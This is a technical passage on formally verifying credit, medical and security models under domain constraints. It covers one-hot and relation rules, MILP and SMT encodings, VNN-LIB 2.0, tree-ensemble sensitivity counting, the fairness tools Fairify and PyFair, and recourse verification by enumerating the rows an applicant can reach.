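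Domain constraints can also tighten the encoding of the network, because $l$ and $u$ are the smallest and largest values that reach the ReLU. If the weighted sum with weights 2, 1 and −3 feeds a ReLU, the box gives limits of −3 and 3, while the one-hot rule lowers the upper limit to 2. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) compares this encoding with an older one that uses a single constant, the larger of $-l$ and $u$, on both sides. Here that constant would be 3 with or without the one-hot rule, so the older encoding would not benefit from the lower limit. Anderson and colleagues derive the tightest possible linear description of a single ReLU with one-hot inputs. They measured large reductions in solving time on networks for handwritten digits, but those results don't show how much the one-hot version would reduce solving time on tabular models.

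### Splitting by category

Many verifiers accept only boxes. A tester can use them for tables with categories by running one query per combination of categories. Each query fixes all the one-hot columns to 0 or 1, which leaves a box over the numerical columns. If no relation links the numerical columns to one another, the queries together cover exactly the valid domain, except that they also allow fractional counts.

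The number of queries is the product of the group sizes. A table with 7 credit grades, 14 loan purposes and 5 kinds of housing has $7 \times 14 \times 5 = 490$ combinations. At one minute each, the queries take just over eight hours, and another yes/no column doubles their number to 980. The property holds only if all the queries succeed, so a single timeout leaves it unproven. Constraints between categories reduce the number, because the tester can skip impossible combinations. If a local query keeps the applicant's purpose and housing fixed, only the 7 grades need checking.

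A MILP solver also divides the problem by category, but it need not check every combination. It can fix the grade, let the other category variables take fractional values, and compute the best score still possible. If that score does not violate the property, the solver discards all 70 combinations for that grade at once.

Splitting can express more than categories. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, build input conditions from constant limits on single columns. They turn "and" into the intersection of boxes, "or" into their union and "not" into the complement. The rule that open accounts cannot exceed total accounts compares two columns, so it does not have this form, but for whole numbers a list of boxes can replace it. In the toy credit model from the previous section, the tester can make one box for each $k$ from 0 to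 50, with open accounts fixed at $k$ and total accounts running from $k$ to 50. These 51 boxes contain exactly the 1,326 valid rows. For continuous columns, boxes can only approximate a slanted boundary.

### The instalment rule and computed columns

The instalment formula multiplies the amount by powers of the rate, so it is not linear. Once the tester fixes the rate and the term, however, everything except the amount becomes a constant, and the rule is $I = kL$, where $k$ is the monthly instalment per dollar borrowed. At 1% a month, $k$ is about 0.033214 for 36 months and 0.022244 for 60. To leave the term open, the query can split the amount into two parts, $L = L_{36} + L_{60}$, and allow only the part for the chosen term to be above zero:

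$$0\le L_{36}\le 40000\,t_{36},\qquad 0\le L_{60}\le 40000\,t_{60},\qquad I = 0.033214\,L_{36} + 0.022244\,L_{60}$$

If the lender uses a fixed list of rates, each rate can be another category. If the rate can take any value, the tester can cut its range into narrow intervals. Since $k$ increases with the rate, the instalment in each interval lies between two linear limits. For 36-month loans of 10,000 dollars at rates from 1.00% to 1.01%, it lies between about 332.14 and 332.72 dollars. These limits admit some invalid rows, so the tester has to check any counterexample against the exact formula. An SMT solver for nonlinear arithmetic can use the formula directly, but this usually takes much more computation.

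Another option is to stop treating the instalment as an input. The tester puts a layer in front of the model to compute the instalment from the amount, and the verifier searches only over the columns that can vary freely. If the rate and term are fixed, this layer is a single multiplication. Total debt can be computed the same way, as the sum of mortgage and credit-card debt. Every row then satisfies the equation, so no counterexamples need to be removed for breaking it. The query still has to include any separate limit on the instalment, because the computed value may exceed it.

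Benchmark designers have used similar methods to get around the limits of the file format. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes examples. The LinearizeNN benchmark checks whether a controller's output stays close to a linear function of its input, and its designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output, followed by a linear layer. The ml4acopf benchmark tests predictions for power grids, and its network includes the sines and cosines in the grid's physical constraints because the format has no trigonometric functions.

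The third, SAT ReLU, builds the 0/1 requirement into the network. The inputs may take any value from 0 to 1, but the network has a second output that is positive whenever an input is strictly between 0 and 1, and the query requires that output to be at most 0. One way to compute it is to sum $\min(x_i, 1-x_i)$ over the columns. The sum is 0 when every column is 0 or 1, and 1 at (0.5, 0.5, 0).

### Rounding tolerance

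Since lenders round instalments to the cent, the instalment rule needs a tolerance:

$$-0.005 \le I - kL \le 0.005$$

The constant $k$ then needs enough digits. Rounding it to 0.0332 gives an instalment of 332.00 dollars for the 10,000-dollar loan, which is 14 cents off, so the rule would exclude this loan and nearly every other real one. Standardisation shrinks the tolerance. If instalments have a standard deviation of 250 dollars, a tolerance of half a cent becomes 0.00002 in the model's units, which is close to solvers' own error tolerances.

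A solver may return a row that has 0.999999 in a 0/1 column or slightly violates an inequality. The tester should round the row to a record that could exist, check it against the original rules, and run the deployed model on it. If the model no longer violates the property, the rounded row is not a counterexample. For a proof, the safe choice is to make the constraints slightly looser than the real rules.

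Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that broke the specification by a small amount. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem, because a property may hold on the stated input set and fail on a slightly larger one. Two verifiers could then give opposite answers and both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers allowed no tolerance on the inputs. They allowed an error of 0.0001 on the outputs because different software can compute slightly different results for the same network. A counterexample that needed this allowance earned full points but did not count against a verifier that had proved the property.

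Under such a rule, an exact equation between two input columns is impractical. Most decimal fractions have no exact binary form, so even a correct instalment will usually differ from $kL$ in the last digit. Either the constraint has to include the tolerance, or a layer has to compute the instalment column.

### What a box-only verifier loses

The highest-scoring tools at VNN-COMP 2026 use bound propagation. They start with limits on the inputs and compute limits on the values in each layer until they reach the output. If the limits are too loose to determine whether the property holds, the tools split the problem into smaller parts and repeat.

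For the toy credit model, whose score is total accounts minus open accounts plus 3, this method gives a range of −47 to 53 over the box. The range on the valid domain is 3 to 53. Computing tighter limits does not help, because the box contains a row that scores −47. The box leaves out the constraint that a high number of open accounts requires a high total.

Splitting the input ranges can prove the property if the verifier also checks that open accounts do not exceed total accounts. Suppose it divides each column into blocks of at most four consecutive whole numbers, giving 13 blocks per column and 169 pieces. In 78 pieces, every row has more open accounts than total accounts, so the verifier can discard them. The score is at least 0 in the other 91, so the property holds. A MILP solver needs only one more inequality for the same proof. The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of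 related columns.

The tester can also add a second output equal to total accounts minus open accounts, then ask for a row where that output is at least 0 and the score is negative. This query expresses the constraint exactly, but a verifier that computes separate limits for the two outputs still cannot settle it at first, because each condition can be met somewhere in the box even though no row meets both. Some tools track how quantities depend on each other. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, uses zonotopes, shapes that record linear dependencies between values, and its developers credit them for its handling of relations between inputs.

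### Constraints on tree ensembles

Lenders often use ensembles of decision trees instead of neural networks. Each tree sends a row through a series of tests, such as whether age is below 50, to a leaf that holds a number, and the model adds up the numbers from all the trees. The rows that reach a given leaf form a box. The rows that reach a given combination of leaves, one from each tree, also form a box, and the model's output is constant within it.

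*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) uses this structure in a verifier called Veritas. Veritas searches for the row with the highest output by choosing one leaf per tree, and it keeps a partial choice only if the boxes of the chosen leaves overlap. At each step it extends the choice with the highest sum of the leaf values chosen so far and the largest value still possible in each remaining tree. This sum is never below the highest output a choice can lead to, so the first complete choice with the highest sum is optimal. If time runs out, Veritas returns an upper limit on the output, and a variant of the search also provides a concrete row and a lower limit.

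Veritas applies domain constraints during the search. It rejects a partial choice of leaves as soon as the box they define contains no valid row, since adding more leaves can only make the box smaller. Devos and colleagues argue that filtering the results only after the search would be inefficient, because the constraints often exclude large parts of the search space.

Suppose one tree adds 2 points for the first category and another adds 1 point for the second. Without constraints, the maximum total is 3. The one-hot rule allows only one category at a time, so the solver can't choose both leaves, and the maximum falls to 2. The rule also fails here if the columns can take fractional values. A tree usually tests whether a 0/1 column is below 0.5, so at (0.5, 0.5, 0) both categories count as present even though the columns sum to 1.

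A relation between two columns is also easy to test on a box. If open accounts range from $a$ to $b$ and total accounts from $c$ to $d$, the box contains a valid row exactly when $a \le d$ (assuming the limits are whole numbers). Testing several constraints separately is not enough, because different rows in the box may satisfy different constraints while no row satisfies all of them. The verifier then needs a solver to check whether the box contains a valid row.

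Devos and colleagues tried one-hot rules on a football model with 126 trees, where each of two consecutive actions had to be exactly one type, such as a pass or a shot. In their larger comparison, with 2,160 random problems on each of four datasets, Veritas found the exact answer three to five times as often as MERGE, the best earlier method for checking robustness. Those problems had only range constraints, so its speed with relation constraints is less certain.

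MILP solvers can handle tree ensembles too. In the usual encoding, each distinct question gets a 0/1 variable, exactly one leaf per tree is active, and a leaf can be active only if the answers match its path. The answers must also be consistent, so a yes to "under 40" requires a yes to "under 50". One-hot rules apply directly to the category variables. To require that open accounts not exceed total accounts, the encoding also needs variables for the column values themselves, with conditional bounds that connect them to the answers. Any linear relation can be written this way, but solving can be slow. According to Devos and colleagues, MERGE was already orders of magnitude faster than an exact MILP method, though it gave only bounds when it could not finish.

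### What VNN-LIB can express and what solvers accept

Most neural network verifiers read queries in VNN-LIB, a text format that describes the conditions a counterexample must satisfy. The network is in a separate file. Version 1.0 covers one network with one input and one output, and has no formal grammar or number types. Roy, Antony and colleagues report in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) that solvers had implemented incompatible variants of version 1.0.

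Accounts differ on whether version 1.0 could express arithmetic constraints. According to Roy and colleagues, version 2.0 has the same logical connectives, comparisons and arithmetic as 1.0. Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic constraints among the things that 1.0 could not specify. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so both accounts may be fair, with Roy and colleagues describing the intended language and Ladner and colleagues describing what tools accepted in practice. The extra layers in LinearizeNN suggest that benchmark designers could not rely on arithmetic in the query.

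Version 2.0, which Roy and colleagues set out in May 2026, defines the language precisely. It has "and", "or", six comparisons, addition, subtraction and multiplication. That is enough for most domain constraints:

```
(assert (or (== X[0,0] 0.0) (== X[0,0] 1.0)))
(assert (== (+ X[0,0] X[0,1] X[0,2]) 1.0))
(assert (<= (+ (* 5.0 X[0,3]) 11.0) (+ (* 12.0 X[0,4]) 25.0)))
(assert (or (== X[0,0] 0.0) (<= X[0,5] 25000.0)))
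```

The first line restricts one category column to 0 or 1, and the other columns in the group each need the same line. The second line completes the one-hot rule, and the third relates the standardised numbers of open and total accounts. The last line caps the amount of 36-month loans, if the first column stands for that term and the amount is in dollars. The language has no "if", so this line uses "or" to require that either the term is not 36 months or the amount is at most 25,000.

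The format has no division or power operator, but a tester can still encode the instalment formula for a fixed term by writing the power as repeated multiplication and multiplying both sides by the formula's denominator. The format also has no quantifiers, so a tester can only check whether some input meets the conditions, and cannot express the claim that every refused applicant has some way to get approved.

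Every input has an element type, such as a 32-bit floating-point number or a 32-bit integer, and an expression cannot mix types. Many tabular models take all their columns as one block of floating-point numbers, so a query cannot declare a single column an integer. The user can either list the permitted values with "or", which takes 51 alternatives for a count from 0 to 50, or leave the column continuous and accept that some counterexamples may contain fractions.

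A type called "real" lets the solver treat the network's arithmetic as exact, even though the deployed software rounds its results. Version 2.0 also allows a query to include several networks and declare that two of them are the same, which is useful for comparing two applicants. A query can refer to values inside a network too, so it can limit an instalment that an added layer computes.

A solver need not support all of this. The standard lets a tool declare which features it lacks, such as nonlinear arithmetic or multiple networks. At VNN-COMP 2026, every benchmark in the main track came in both version 1.0 and version 2.0. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools handled most of the 2.0 files and used the 1.0 version when a file contained a construct they did not recognize. The extended track included four benchmarks that existed only in version 2.0, and six tools scored points in that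 track. Agate could not yet read strict inequalities, and SobolBox accepted only version 1.0.

The competition's benchmarks mostly concern images, control systems and computer systems, so a good result is weak evidence that a solver handles one-hot groups or relations between the columns of a loan table. A tester can check this with the toy credit model. Under the rule that open accounts cannot exceed total accounts, the correct answer to "can the score be negative?" is UNSAT. A solver that returns 50 open accounts and a total of 0 has not applied the rule.

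## Solver-based verification of lending, medical and security models

A solver can refute individual fairness by finding one pair of rows that differ only in protected columns, such as race, sex or age, and get different decisions. It must rule out every such pair to prove individual fairness.

### Fairify on 25 neural networks

*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) uses the SMT solver Z3 to test 25 neural networks for individual fairness. Eight predict whether a bank's client will take out a term deposit (Bank Marketing data), five predict credit risk (German Credit) and twelve predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars (Adult Census). Sixteen of the 25 came from Kaggle. The networks have between 10 and 318 neurons.

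With $P$ for the protected columns, the query asks for two rows $x$ and $x'$ such that

$$\bigwedge_i \left(lb_i \le x_i, x'_i \le ub_i\right) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{j \notin P} x_j = x'_j \;\wedge\; \bigvee_{k \in P} x_k \ne x'_k$$

and the network decides differently on them. The limits $lb_i$ and $ub_i$ come from the training data, for instance 1 to 100 working hours a week. Each category is a single column of numeric codes, so there is no one-hot rule to encode. The query has no relation constraints.

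Z3 alone settled only one of the 25 networks, with 30 hours for each. Fairify therefore cuts the column ranges into pieces: 510 for Bank Marketing, 201 for German Credit and 16,000 for Adult. Within a small piece, many ReLU neurons always output zero. Fairify proves this neuron by neuron and deletes those neurons, which leaves the network's output in that piece unchanged. If Z3 still hasn't returned an answer after 100 seconds, Fairify also deletes neurons that stayed at zero in 1,000 random runs and look unlikely to become active. That step can change the output, so the result then holds for the smaller network, which Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying in place of the original.

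Fairify found violations in 19 networks within half an hour each, and in three more after an hour with finer pieces. It proved none of the 25 fair as a whole. The half-hour runs show how differently networks can fail:

| Network | Pieces in total | Pieces tried | Violation found | Proved fair | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit 3 | 201 | 201 | 195 | 6 | 0 |
| German Credit 4 | 201 | 201 | 2 | 199 | 0 |
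| Bank Marketing 6 | 510 | 510 | 156 | 354 | 0 |
| Bank Marketing 1 | 510 | 75 | 9 | 58 | 8 |
| Adult 2 | 16,000 | 15 | 4 | 3 | 8 |

The German Credit 3 and 4 networks have 23 and 24 neurons. Both count as unfair, but one has violations in almost every piece and the other in only two. The piece-by-piece results are therefore more useful than the overall verdict to a developer who wants to repair a network.

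A proof for one piece covers only pairs that lie inside it, so the protected column can't be split across pieces. If a piece ended at age 40, no query would compare a 35-year-old with a 45-year-old. In the half-hour runs, the size limits were wide enough to avoid splitting the protected columns in the main results: age for Bank Marketing, sex for German Credit and race for Adult.

### A counterexample that describes nobody

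Biswas and Rajan print one of their counterexamples, a pair of people for the third Adult network. Z3 found the pair in about 21 seconds, after Fairify had removed 86% of the neurons for that part of the input space. Both people are 89 years old and work 59 hours a week, which is unusual but possible, whereas the values in their education columns are a bigger problem.

Adult records education twice, as a category and as a number from 1 to 16, and each category has its own number. The piece allows ten categories and six numbers, so at most six of its 60 combinations can be valid. Both rows of the printed pair have category code 9 and number 14. If the codes follow alphabetical order, as they do in common encoding software, code 9 is a bachelor's degree, while 14 is the number for a master's, so both rows are invalid.

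Biswas and Rajan describe the pair as two people who differ only in race, but in the dataset's usual column order, the value that changes is sex. If the categories are coded alphabetically, both rows have the relationship value "husband", so the second row describes a woman listed as a husband.

The network may well be unfair to valid pairs too, but this pair is poor evidence of that. Z3 could have excluded it, because the link between the two education columns is a list of 16 permitted combinations joined by "or". Biswas and Rajan even define a version of the property, targeted fairness, that restricts the query to a chosen group of people. They describe the restriction as a set of arbitrary linear constraints, but their formula contains only a range for each column.

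Counterexamples from the Bank Marketing dataset are more likely to describe possible clients, at least with respect to the protected column, age. Changing a retired client's age from 65 to 30 produces an unusual row, but it doesn't violate any arithmetic or definitional rule.

### PyFair's dual network

PyFair, the tool by Huang and colleagues, joins two copies of a network into a dual network. If $p$ stands for the protected columns and $n$ for the rest, one copy reads $(p, n)$ and the other reads $(p', n)$, and the dual network outputs 1 if the two decisions differ. The search covers the paired domain

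$$D_2 = \{(p,n,p') : (p,n)\in D,\ (p',n)\in D,\ p\ne p'\}$$

where $D$ is the domain for a single row. The original network is unfair exactly when the dual network outputs 1 somewhere in $D_2$.

This definition requires both rows to be valid, so the result depends on what the user puts into $D$. Huang and colleagues define $D$ as the product of the columns' domains. They list limits for continuous columns, finite sets of values for whole numbers and categories, and the one-hot rule, but no rule that links sex to relationship. PyFair as described would therefore accept the female husband, just as Fairify does. But the equivalence holds for any $D$, so a user can add the rule without changing the method.

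Huang and colleagues ran two kinds of search on the Fairify networks. The simpler one uses PyCT, the tool underneath PyFair, which starts from an existing row and changes only the protected column. With 1,500 starting rows, it found violations in 23 of the 25 networks, compared with Fairify's 19. These included five networks where Fairify had found none, but PyCT missed a violation that Fairify had found in German Credit 4. Fairify had a time limit of half an hour, while PyCT's recorded times for three networks were 10 hours or more. If PyCT's starting row is a real record, one of the two people in the resulting pair exists, so the tester only needs to check whether the other could exist.

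Both rows in the dual-network check can be synthetic. The check found violations in 15 of 17 networks: all 12 Adult networks, with race, age and sex protected, and 3 of the 5 German Credit networks, with age and sex protected. Only one protected column has to differ, so some of the Adult pairs may change only race or age, and the totals don't show how many pairs depend on an impossible combination of sex and relationship.

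Huang and colleagues also drew rows from the datasets, changed the protected value at random and counted how often the decision changed. The rate was between 0.78% and 2.48% for the twelve Adult networks. It was 0 for four Bank Marketing networks in which both Fairify and PyCT had found violations. The zeros suggest that these violations affect few real clients. They don't prove that the solvers' pairs are invalid, because random changes can miss a violation that occurs only at one particular age, whereas a solver computes that age directly.

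Retraining, too, can leave violations rare but not absent. One Adult network changed its decision for 9.33% of the sampled rows. In three versions retrained on examples of discrimination, the rate fell to 2.61%, 1.24% and 1.00%, but PyFair still found a violation in each, so a yes/no verdict reflects little of the improvement.

### Husbands, wives and proxies

The rule that husbands are men and wives are women removes the impossible pairs. But a query that changes only sex then has no valid pairs for husbands or wives, who make up nearly half of the Adult records.

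The rule can also hide discrimination. Suppose every married man has the value "husband" and every married woman the value "wife", and compare two lending models. Model A refuses married applicants whose sex is female. Model B never reads the sex column and refuses everyone recorded as a wife. On valid rows they make identical decisions, since a married woman and a wife are the same person. The choice of query determines what a solver reports:

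| Query | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Change sex only, any row in the box | Unfair | Fair |
| Change sex only, both rows valid | Fair | Fair |
| Change sex and swap "husband" with "wife", both rows valid | Unfair | Unfair |

The query over the box finds a violation in model A. The counterexample is an impossible person, but the finding about how the model uses the sex column is still correct. The same query finds no violation in model B, even though B treats every real applicant exactly as A does. When rows must be valid, the query finds no violation in either model, and the result is vacuous for married people. Only the last query compares a married man with the married woman who matches him in everything else, so it is the one that fits the question a regulator would ask.

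The swap is easy to write for one-hot columns. If $h$ and $w$ are the columns for husbands and wives, the query adds $h' = w$ and $w' = h$ and keeps the other relationship columns equal. Neither tool has a built-in option that does quite this. In PyFair, a user could declare relationship a protected column along with sex, but then a pair could differ in relationship alone, for example a husband and a son living with his parents. The swap has to go into the paired domain because it is a rule about two rows.

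Fairify has a relaxed query in which a chosen column may differ by up to a set amount between the two people being compared. This suits age, where five years is a small difference, but it makes little sense for category codes. In alphabetical order, "husband" is 0 and "wife" is 5, so a tolerance wide enough to swap them also permits every other change of relationship. Biswas and Rajan tested such relaxed queries on all 25 networks, including a query about race that ignored marital status. They found violations in 21 networks with one set of relaxed queries and in 22 with another. Some of these violations may have nothing to do with race, because a model that uses marital status can give two people different decisions based on that alone.

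Someone still has to decide which columns should change when sex is changed. Relationship is an easy case because its values refer to sex. Occupation and working hours are harder because both may reflect discrimination elsewhere, and a solver can't determine whether they should change.

### Sensitivity of tree ensembles

For tree ensembles, researchers study nearly the same property as sensitivity. A model is sensitive to a set of columns if changing only those columns can change its decision. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, add a requirement on confidence. If $c(x)$ is the sum of the trees' outputs and $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns it into a probability, the two rows must satisfy

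$$\sigma(c(x)) \ge 0.5 + p \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma(c(x')) \le 0.5 - p$$

Their example is a small model that recommends television shows. Changing one column moves the score from −1.1 to 0.7, or from 25% to 67%. Changing another moves it from 10.1 to −9.9, from a near-certain yes to a near-certain no. With $p = 0.4$, only the larger change counts. This excludes decisions that were already close, but not invalid rows, on which a model can be just as confident.

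Ahmad and colleagues proved that checking sensitivity is NP-hard even if only one column may change. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, extended this to trees with a single split. Their proof uses the problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers $u_1, \dots, u_n$ add up to $k$. For each number, one tree adds $u_i$ to the total if column $i$ is 1. A last tree splits on the sensitive column and adds either $-k-0.5$ or $-k+0.5$. Changing the sensitive column then flips the sign of the total only if the chosen numbers add up to exactly $k$. A fast method for checking sensitivity would therefore also solve this older problem, which has no known fast general method.

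In practice, solvers can still handle large ensembles. Varshney and colleagues use MILP with two copies of the tree encoding from the previous section, one for each row. Most of their speed comes from leaves whose path doesn't test a sensitive column. If one row reaches such a leaf, the other does too. The encoding can therefore set the two leaf variables equal and drop those leaves from the comparison of scores. They tested their tool, SViM, on 36 ensembles from 18 datasets, and it handled ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8. The basic encoding keeps the results of tests on the same column consistent but has no rule linking different columns.

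### Looking for pairs close to the data

Varshney and colleagues noticed that their solver often returned rows unlike any in the data, and they propose two remedies. One is to ask for the most plausible pair. For each column $f$, they compute $\pi_f(v)$, the share of training rows that fall between the same two tree thresholds as the value $v$. The solver then maximises

$$u(x,x') = \prod_f \pi_f(x_f)\,\pi_f(x'_f)$$

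(In practice it maximises the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.)

This treats the columns as independent, but relation constraints apply to columns that depend on each other. Suppose 40% of the people in a table are husbands, 5% are wives and a third are women. For these two columns, a female husband scores $0.40 \times 0.33$, or about 0.13, while a female wife scores about 0.017. The impossible combination therefore scores about eight times higher. Varshney and colleagues acknowledge that the method works less well when columns depend strongly on each other.

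Their other remedy is to exclude cavities from the sensitivity query. A cavity is a box over a few columns that contains no training row. An SMT solver finds cavities by searching single columns first and then combinations. For example, if no woman in the data is a husband, that combination is a cavity over two columns, and the query can exclude it without anyone writing the rule by hand. The same applies to a bachelor's degree paired with an education number of 14.

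Maximising plausibility only changes which pair the solver returns, so a proof that no sensitive pair exists still covers the whole box. Excluding cavities shrinks the domain, so a proof then depends on each cavity being impossible, not just rare. In a table with 1,000 rows, the size of German Credit, a combination that one applicant in 1,000 has will be missing with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, and the proof would then leave those applicants out. Conversely, a single miscoded record of a female husband would fill the cavity and allow the combination everywhere. It makes sense to use cavities to suggest rules and have a person check them before they go into a proof.

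### Counting sensitive regions

One pair of inputs can show that a model is sensitive, but not how much of the input space is affected. The thresholds in the trees divide that space into regions of constant output, and Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, count the sensitive ones. A region is sensitive if another region lies within $d$ thresholds of it in the sensitive columns, has the same position in all other columns, and has an output that differs by more than a set gap.

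In a small example, the trees split one column at 3 and 4 and another at 2 and 3. This gives three intervals per column and nine regions in total. With $d = 1$ and a gap of 80, two of the nine regions are sensitive, because their outputs are −15 and 70.

Their tool, XCount, splits the count by pairs of intervals in the sensitive columns. One region can appear in several pairs, so adding up the results would count it more than once. XCount instead keeps a random sample of the sensitive regions found so far. Before adding regions from a new pair, it removes any sampled regions that the new pair also covers. It then estimates the total from the size of the sample and the sampling rate. In their experiments, the settings guarantee an estimate within 10% of the true number with at least 90% probability.

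Naik and colleagues imagine a regulator who requires a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. The share of sensitive regions would be a bad measure for such a rule, because every region counts equally whether it contains thousands of applicants or none. The only constraint applied in the count is the order of the thresholds within each column, so the count includes some regions that contain no valid row.

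Suppose a model's trees split both open accounts and total accounts at 10, 20, 30 and 40, which makes 25 regions. In 10 of them, every row has more open accounts than total accounts. A model that is sensitive only in those 10 would score 40%, although no real applicant would be affected. The count can exclude these regions by requiring, for each threshold $t$, that if total accounts are below $t$, open accounts are too. This leaves exactly the 15 regions that contain a valid row. XCount already applies constraints of the same form within each column.

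Naik and colleagues use the counts to study regularisation, a penalty during training that discourages complicated trees. On Adult, a stronger penalty reduced the number of sensitive regions and barely affected accuracy. They tested each of 13 columns separately on six combinations of tree depth and ensemble size, for a total of 78 cases. In 12 of these, the column tested was either the education category or the education number. Two rows that differ in only one of those columns cannot both be valid, so these cases measure something that cannot happen. The trend may still be right, but it would be more convincing with those cases removed and the relationship column constrained to be consistent with sex.

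Running such a count on the columns of a complete one-hot group one at a time is similarly misleading, because changing a single column always breaks the one-hot rule.

### Medical and security columns

Naik and colleagues include medical data in their tests and explain the algorithm with a small diabetes model of three trees, each of depth 2. The trees' thresholds divide the sensitive column into four intervals. XCount compares each pair of neighbouring intervals in both directions and finds sensitive regions in three of the six comparisons. As with the other datasets, the only constraint on valid inputs is the order of the thresholds.

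For a clinical model this would rarely be enough, because medical tables often contain values computed from other values. For example, a table may list total cholesterol, HDL cholesterol and the ratio of total to HDL. A patient with a total of 200 and an HDL of 50 has a ratio of 4. If a sensitivity query lowers HDL to 40 and keeps the other two columns fixed, the row is invalid because the ratio should now be 5. The query has to let the ratio change with HDL and include the equation that connects the three columns. XCount's tests mostly use a gap of 2, with 0.05 for two physics datasets because their trees produce much smaller numbers. Those values suit a speed test, but in a clinical model the gap should correspond to a difference that matters for treatment, so a clinician would need to choose it.

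In security, the sensitive columns can be the ones an attacker controls. Ahmad and colleagues note that a model sensitive to very few columns is easy to attack. XCount's tests include 320 queries on models trained on a web spam dataset, again without rules that link columns. Two additions would bring such a query closer to a real attack.

A sensitivity check only tests whether two rows get different decisions, but an attacker wants to get from the flagged row to the accepted one, so the direction of change matters. In the botnet data, attackers can only add connections, so the accepted row must have at least as many as the flagged one. The MILP encoding uses a 0/1 variable $p_t$ to record whether a value is below the threshold $t$. If $p$ belongs to the flagged row and $p'$ to the accepted one, the constraint is $p'_t \le p_t$ for every threshold of the connection column. Without this constraint,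 the solver can report an attack that requires undoing connections already made.

A query also has to account for computed columns. If it lets only the length of a web address vary, it misses attacks that also change the number of slashes or dots. If it lets all the columns vary freely, it may return a row describing an address whose parts are longer than the whole. The sensitive columns therefore have to include every column that the software recomputes, and the query has to include the relations between those columns. The result is still only a row, and finding an address or traffic that produces it is a separate task.

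### Running out of time

XCount finished 1,552 of 3,194 queries, with limits of half an hour and 4 gigabytes of memory per query. The next best method, an exact counter called Ganak, finished 721. The ensembles had 10 to 100 trees with a depth of 3 to 6, which is fairly small for commercial credit scoring. XCount finished fewer than half of the queries once the trees contained more than about 400 thresholds in total. SViM can handle 800 trees because finding one sensitive pair is much easier than counting them all.

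For neural networks, the hard part is proving fairness. Huang and colleagues made five German Credit networks fair by setting every weight that leads out of the age column to zero, so age has no effect on the output. This is clear from the weights, but PyFair doesn't use that shortcut and has to check every path through the dual network. Within the 1,800-second limit, it proved only two of the five fair, one in 40 seconds and the other in 1,798. Those two networks have fewer than 25 neurons each, and the three it could not finish in time have between 64 and 138.

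Those two proofs remain correct whatever relation constraints a tester adds later, but the violations Fairify found may not hold under those constraints. Fairify refuted ten of the twelve Adult networks. Each of the ten would need another run, with the rules for education and relationship in the query, to determine whether the network also treats differently two people who could exist.

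## Enumerating the rows an applicant can reach

For a single loan applicant, the constraints often leave so few possible rows that a tester can list them all and run the model on each. The tester then avoids encoding the model for a solver, the step that made fairness proofs so slow even for small networks. In *Prediction Without Preclusion*, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) use this approach to find people who can do nothing to change a model's refusal. They call such a refusal a fixed prediction, and they call checking for one recourse verification.

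The rows a person can get to, including their current one, form that person's reachable set:

$$R_A(x) = \{x + a : a \in A(x)\}$$

Here $x$ is the current row, $a$ is a list of changes, one per column, and $A(x)$ contains every such list the person can carry out. The method returns "yes" if the model approves at least one row in the enumerated set, and "no" if the set is complete and the model refuses every row in it. If the set is incomplete and contains no approved row, the method abstains. Recourse requires only one approved row, so an impossible row in the set can produce a false "yes".

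### Which changes count as possible

Actionability constraints define $A(x)$. Some restrict how the row can change. For example, a person's number of dependents may have to stay the same, and a column for having a PhD can only go from 0 to 1. Others are ordinary domain constraints on the new row, such as the one-hot rule.

Some changes force others. An applicant who adds two years to their account history also gets two years older, so age can change even though nobody can choose it.

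Take a model that gives 1 point to applicants aged 25 or over, 2 points for a guarantor, and 0, 1 or 2 points for low, middle or high savings. It approves anyone with at least 5 points. A 22-year-old with low savings and no guarantor applies. Age is fixed, the applicant may add a guarantor, and exactly one of the three savings bands applies. That gives six reachable rows, with these scores:

| | Low savings | Middle savings | High savings |
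|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantor | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Guarantor | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The model predicts refusal for all six rows, so the prediction is fixed. Without the one-hot rule, the three savings columns can take any combination of 0 and 1, which gives 16 rows instead of six. One of these rows, with a guarantor and both middle and high savings, scores 5. The answer becomes "yes", but nobody can follow the advice because an applicant can't have two savings levels at once.

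A constraint that makes one feature change with another can let an applicant reach an approval that would otherwise be impossible. In Kothari and colleagues' version of the German Credit data, each extra year at the same address adds a year to the applicant's age. Under that rule, our applicant could stay there for three years, turn 25, and get the loan with a guarantor and high savings. Whether a three-year wait should count as recourse is a separate question.

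### Building the list

Kothari and colleagues build the set of reachable rows with a MILP solver. The solver finds the change that satisfies the constraints and has the smallest sum of changes across all columns. The program records the new row, adds a constraint that forbids this change, and runs the solver again. When no solution remains, the set is complete. For the 22-year-old, the solver first adds the guarantor, then finds the two changes of savings band, then combines the guarantor with each of those changes, and finds no solution on the sixth run.

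The number of rows grows exponentially with the number of columns that can change. To limit the work, the method divides the columns into groups with no constraints between them and lists the possible values of each group separately. In the German data, age, years at the address and employment form one group, and the guarantor column forms another. Ten independent yes/no columns have 1,024 combinations, but the program only needs to find 20 values. This saves solver runs but not model queries, because a negative answer still requires the model's decision on every combination.

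An applicant's reachable set doesn't depend on the model, so a lender can build it once and test any number of models on it. A partial set is often enough, since a single approved row shows that the applicant can get approved. Kothari and colleagues suggest building partial sets for every applicant first, then completing only those in which the model has approved no rows.

Sometimes a tester can answer "yes" without running the model on the set. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 repaid loans, and a particular applicant can reach the rows of 40 of them. If the model wrongly refuses only 30 of the 1,000, it must approve at least 10 of those 40. This argument works only if the dataset is dense and the model is fairly accurate.

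### How many predictions are fixed

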